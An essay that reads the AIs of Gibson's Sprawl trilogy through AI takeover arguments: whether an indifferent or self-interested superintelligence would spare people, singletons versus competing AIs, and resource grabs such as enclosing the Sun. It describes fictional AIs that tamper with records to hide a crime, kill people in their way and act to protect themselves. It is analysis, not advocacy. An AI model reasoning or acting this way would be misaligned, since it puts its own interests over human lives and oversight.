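The merged mind calls itself the matrix, and the matrix runs on computers that people build, power and repair. As Continuity tells Angie, cyberspace exists by virtue of human agency. If everyone died next week, the power would soon fail, so the merged mind can't let that happen, whatever it thinks of people. This dependence is a much better reason to expect it to spare people than its apparent lack of interest in them.

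This reason is also limited, because the mind needs only the people who keep the reactors and data banks running, and only until it has something better. Gibson's world already has many machines that could do the work, including robot gardeners, cargo drones and the Boxmaker, which has dozens of arms. Bostrom's list of useful means would lead us to expect a mind in this position to build its own power supply and maintenance crew before doing much else. The merged mind shows no sign of having started, though we see it only briefly and soon after it forms.

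The merged mind would have to power anything it wanted to do in the Centauri system from our own solar system. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun is only eight light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. A mind that cared only about talking with Centauri could always do a little better with a little more energy, because a stronger transmitter sends more words a year, a larger dish picks up a fainter answer, and more computers make better sense of it. Yudkowsky says this is enough to make a mind want to enclose the whole Sun.

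Gibson's readers never find out whether the merged mind would have gone on sparing people, because it fell apart so soon. *Neuromancer* describes what may be an indifferent superintelligence, but only in its first weeks or months. The power authority is unchanged and Case has a new girlfriend, but these details are little evidence about the long run.

Greenblatt's notes suggest a more cheerful role for Centauri, since he lists aliens that an AI meets among those who might reward it for keeping people alive. A mind that hoped to deal with a neighbour might also want to arrive without having exterminated its makers. *Epistle to the Successor*, a letter addressed to a future AI, makes a similar appeal to self-interest. It argues that a mind that expects to learn a great deal more should keep its options open, and that bringing back a destroyed biosphere would probably take a lot of resources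 and would leave the revived humans much less inclined to trust it. Nothing in the novels suggests that the merged mind or its neighbour ever thought this way, but an indifferent mind could have these reasons.

### One mind or several

Bostrom calls a world in which a single agent makes the highest-level decisions a "singleton". The merged mind, while whole, is at least a candidate for that role. It reaches into the banks and Turing's own records, and it knows of no rival nearer than Centauri. After the break-up there are several minds, perhaps many, along with newer machines such as Continuity.

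A single mind is a greater gamble for people than several competing ones, because their fate depends on what it happens to want. Nobody can stop it, and no rival can offer people better terms. But it is also under no competitive pressure, so it can spare people with a tiny share of its resources if it is even slightly inclined to. Several competing minds keep one another in check, and people may find one that will take their side. But competition may also prevent these minds from being kind. If each must grow as fast as it can or lose to the others, a month's delay that would barely matter to a single mind could make one of them lose everything. Christiano regards war between AIs as the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

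Gibson's fragments don't compete like this. They quarrel with the Boxmaker and ignore it, but they cooperate over Angie, and in *Mona Lisa Overdrive* one voice claims to be several of them at once. The violence begins when other parties want the same thing. Virek pursues a fragment of the old mind and Continuity tries to take back Angie, and in these struggles Jackie dies, and later many mercenaries. This is a small version of what Christiano fears, in which people die because they are useful to one side.

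Soares and Yudkowsky say that a superintelligence would have another reason not to leave people alone, since people who have built one such mind can build another. This happens in the trilogy when other people make Continuity, the loa's enemy, and ironically they make it from biosoft that the fragments themselves supplied. A singleton on the lookout for rivals would have prevented this.

They did so because they wanted a horse, which also complicates Yudkowsky's point about trade. He assumes that a superintelligence can get whatever people offer from other sources, using fewer resources. That holds for labour, and probably for the surgeon and the driver whom the loa needed in *Count Zero*. But Legba needs a living person if he wants to walk in the towns of men as a man does. Horses are extinct in Gibson's world, but in ours, those that survived the car did so largely because some people like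 them. The loa's wish to ride is the sort of preference that would keep human beings in existence, though Angie's life shows that they would not necessarily live well.

### Four labels

Readers call Gibson's machines godlike or indifferent, sometimes hostile, and less often self-interested. "Hostile" here means wishing people harm, and "indifferent" means neither wishing them harm nor caring about their welfare. "Self-interested" describes a mind that acts to protect or enlarge itself, and "godlike" mostly describes its power. A machine could be indifferent, self-interested and godlike at the same time, and Yudkowsky worries about this kind of machine.

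| | The merged mind | The loa | The Boxmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | No | Only to particular enemies | No |
| Indifferent | Probably not entirely | No, though they care more for the horse than for the girl | Very nearly |
| Self-interested | Yes, mildly | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Godlike | In its reach, briefly | As loa are, not as God is | Not any more |

It is easy to rule out hostility in the merged mind, but its indifference is harder to establish than its reputation suggests. The best evidence against indifference is that the crew survive. Wintermute killed without rancour whenever somebody got in its way, including the Turing officers who arrested Case, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of a machine that bears no grudge and kills anyway. The merged mind has just tampered with Turing's records to hide a crime, and Case, Molly and 3Jane all know about it. A strictly indifferent mind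 would have had a small reason to kill them and no reason to spare them. Yet it lets them all live, cures Case and makes him rich. Perhaps the witnesses were harmless, since nobody would believe a thief, and killing them would only have drawn attention. But it could just as easily have left the poison sacs in place. Most likely it has a slight regard for a few people it had used, which is very much what Christiano hopes for, and that regard extends to about half a dozen people and a space colony.

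The evidence suggests that the merged mind was self-interested, since it covered its tracks and looked for company. "Godlike" describes its reach into machines and bodies, but not its lifespan of less than seven years.

The loa are the most self-interested of the three. They secure a horse and protect her, and they destroy the man who threatened them. They aren't hostile to people at large, and they aren't indifferent either, because they notice people constantly, and Brigitte's warning on the beach helped Angie as well as the loa. But the form that caring takes matters very much, as the Yudkowsky and Soares supplement argues, and the loa's caring took the form of surgery on a child.

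Reiss-Davis (2005) makes the boldest case for the fourth label in *Wintermute and Neuromancer, Godlike AIs*, a page from a course at Brown University, arguing that after the merger the machines are so far superior to human beings that the entire Voodoo religion "is formed around them". But the religion was already centuries old, and the fragments took their forms from it. If they are godlike, it is by the standard of a religion whose spirits can be hungry, jealous or wrong.

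World of Weird Things' *when machines won't need us anymore* (2025) says people may be ready for a curious, angry or compassionate god, but asks how they will cope if the god they create doesn't care about them at all. Beauvoir would have an answer, since his own god, Gran Met, is just as remote. But his followers believe Gran Met is good, and he doesn't need their sunlight, as a superintelligence might.

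The Boxmaker is the closest of the three to real indifference, and it is also the safest to be near, because it wants nothing that anyone else needs. Bostrom predicts that a mind with almost any goal will try to stay in existence, but the Boxmaker doesn't protect itself, even though it can't make boxes without power. One could say that making boxes isn't really its goal, only what its arms do. Yudkowsky can accept that such minds are possible. His objection is that they don't decide what happens to everyone else, because less easygoing minds take control first. In *Count Zero*, Samedi decides whether the Boxmaker survives.
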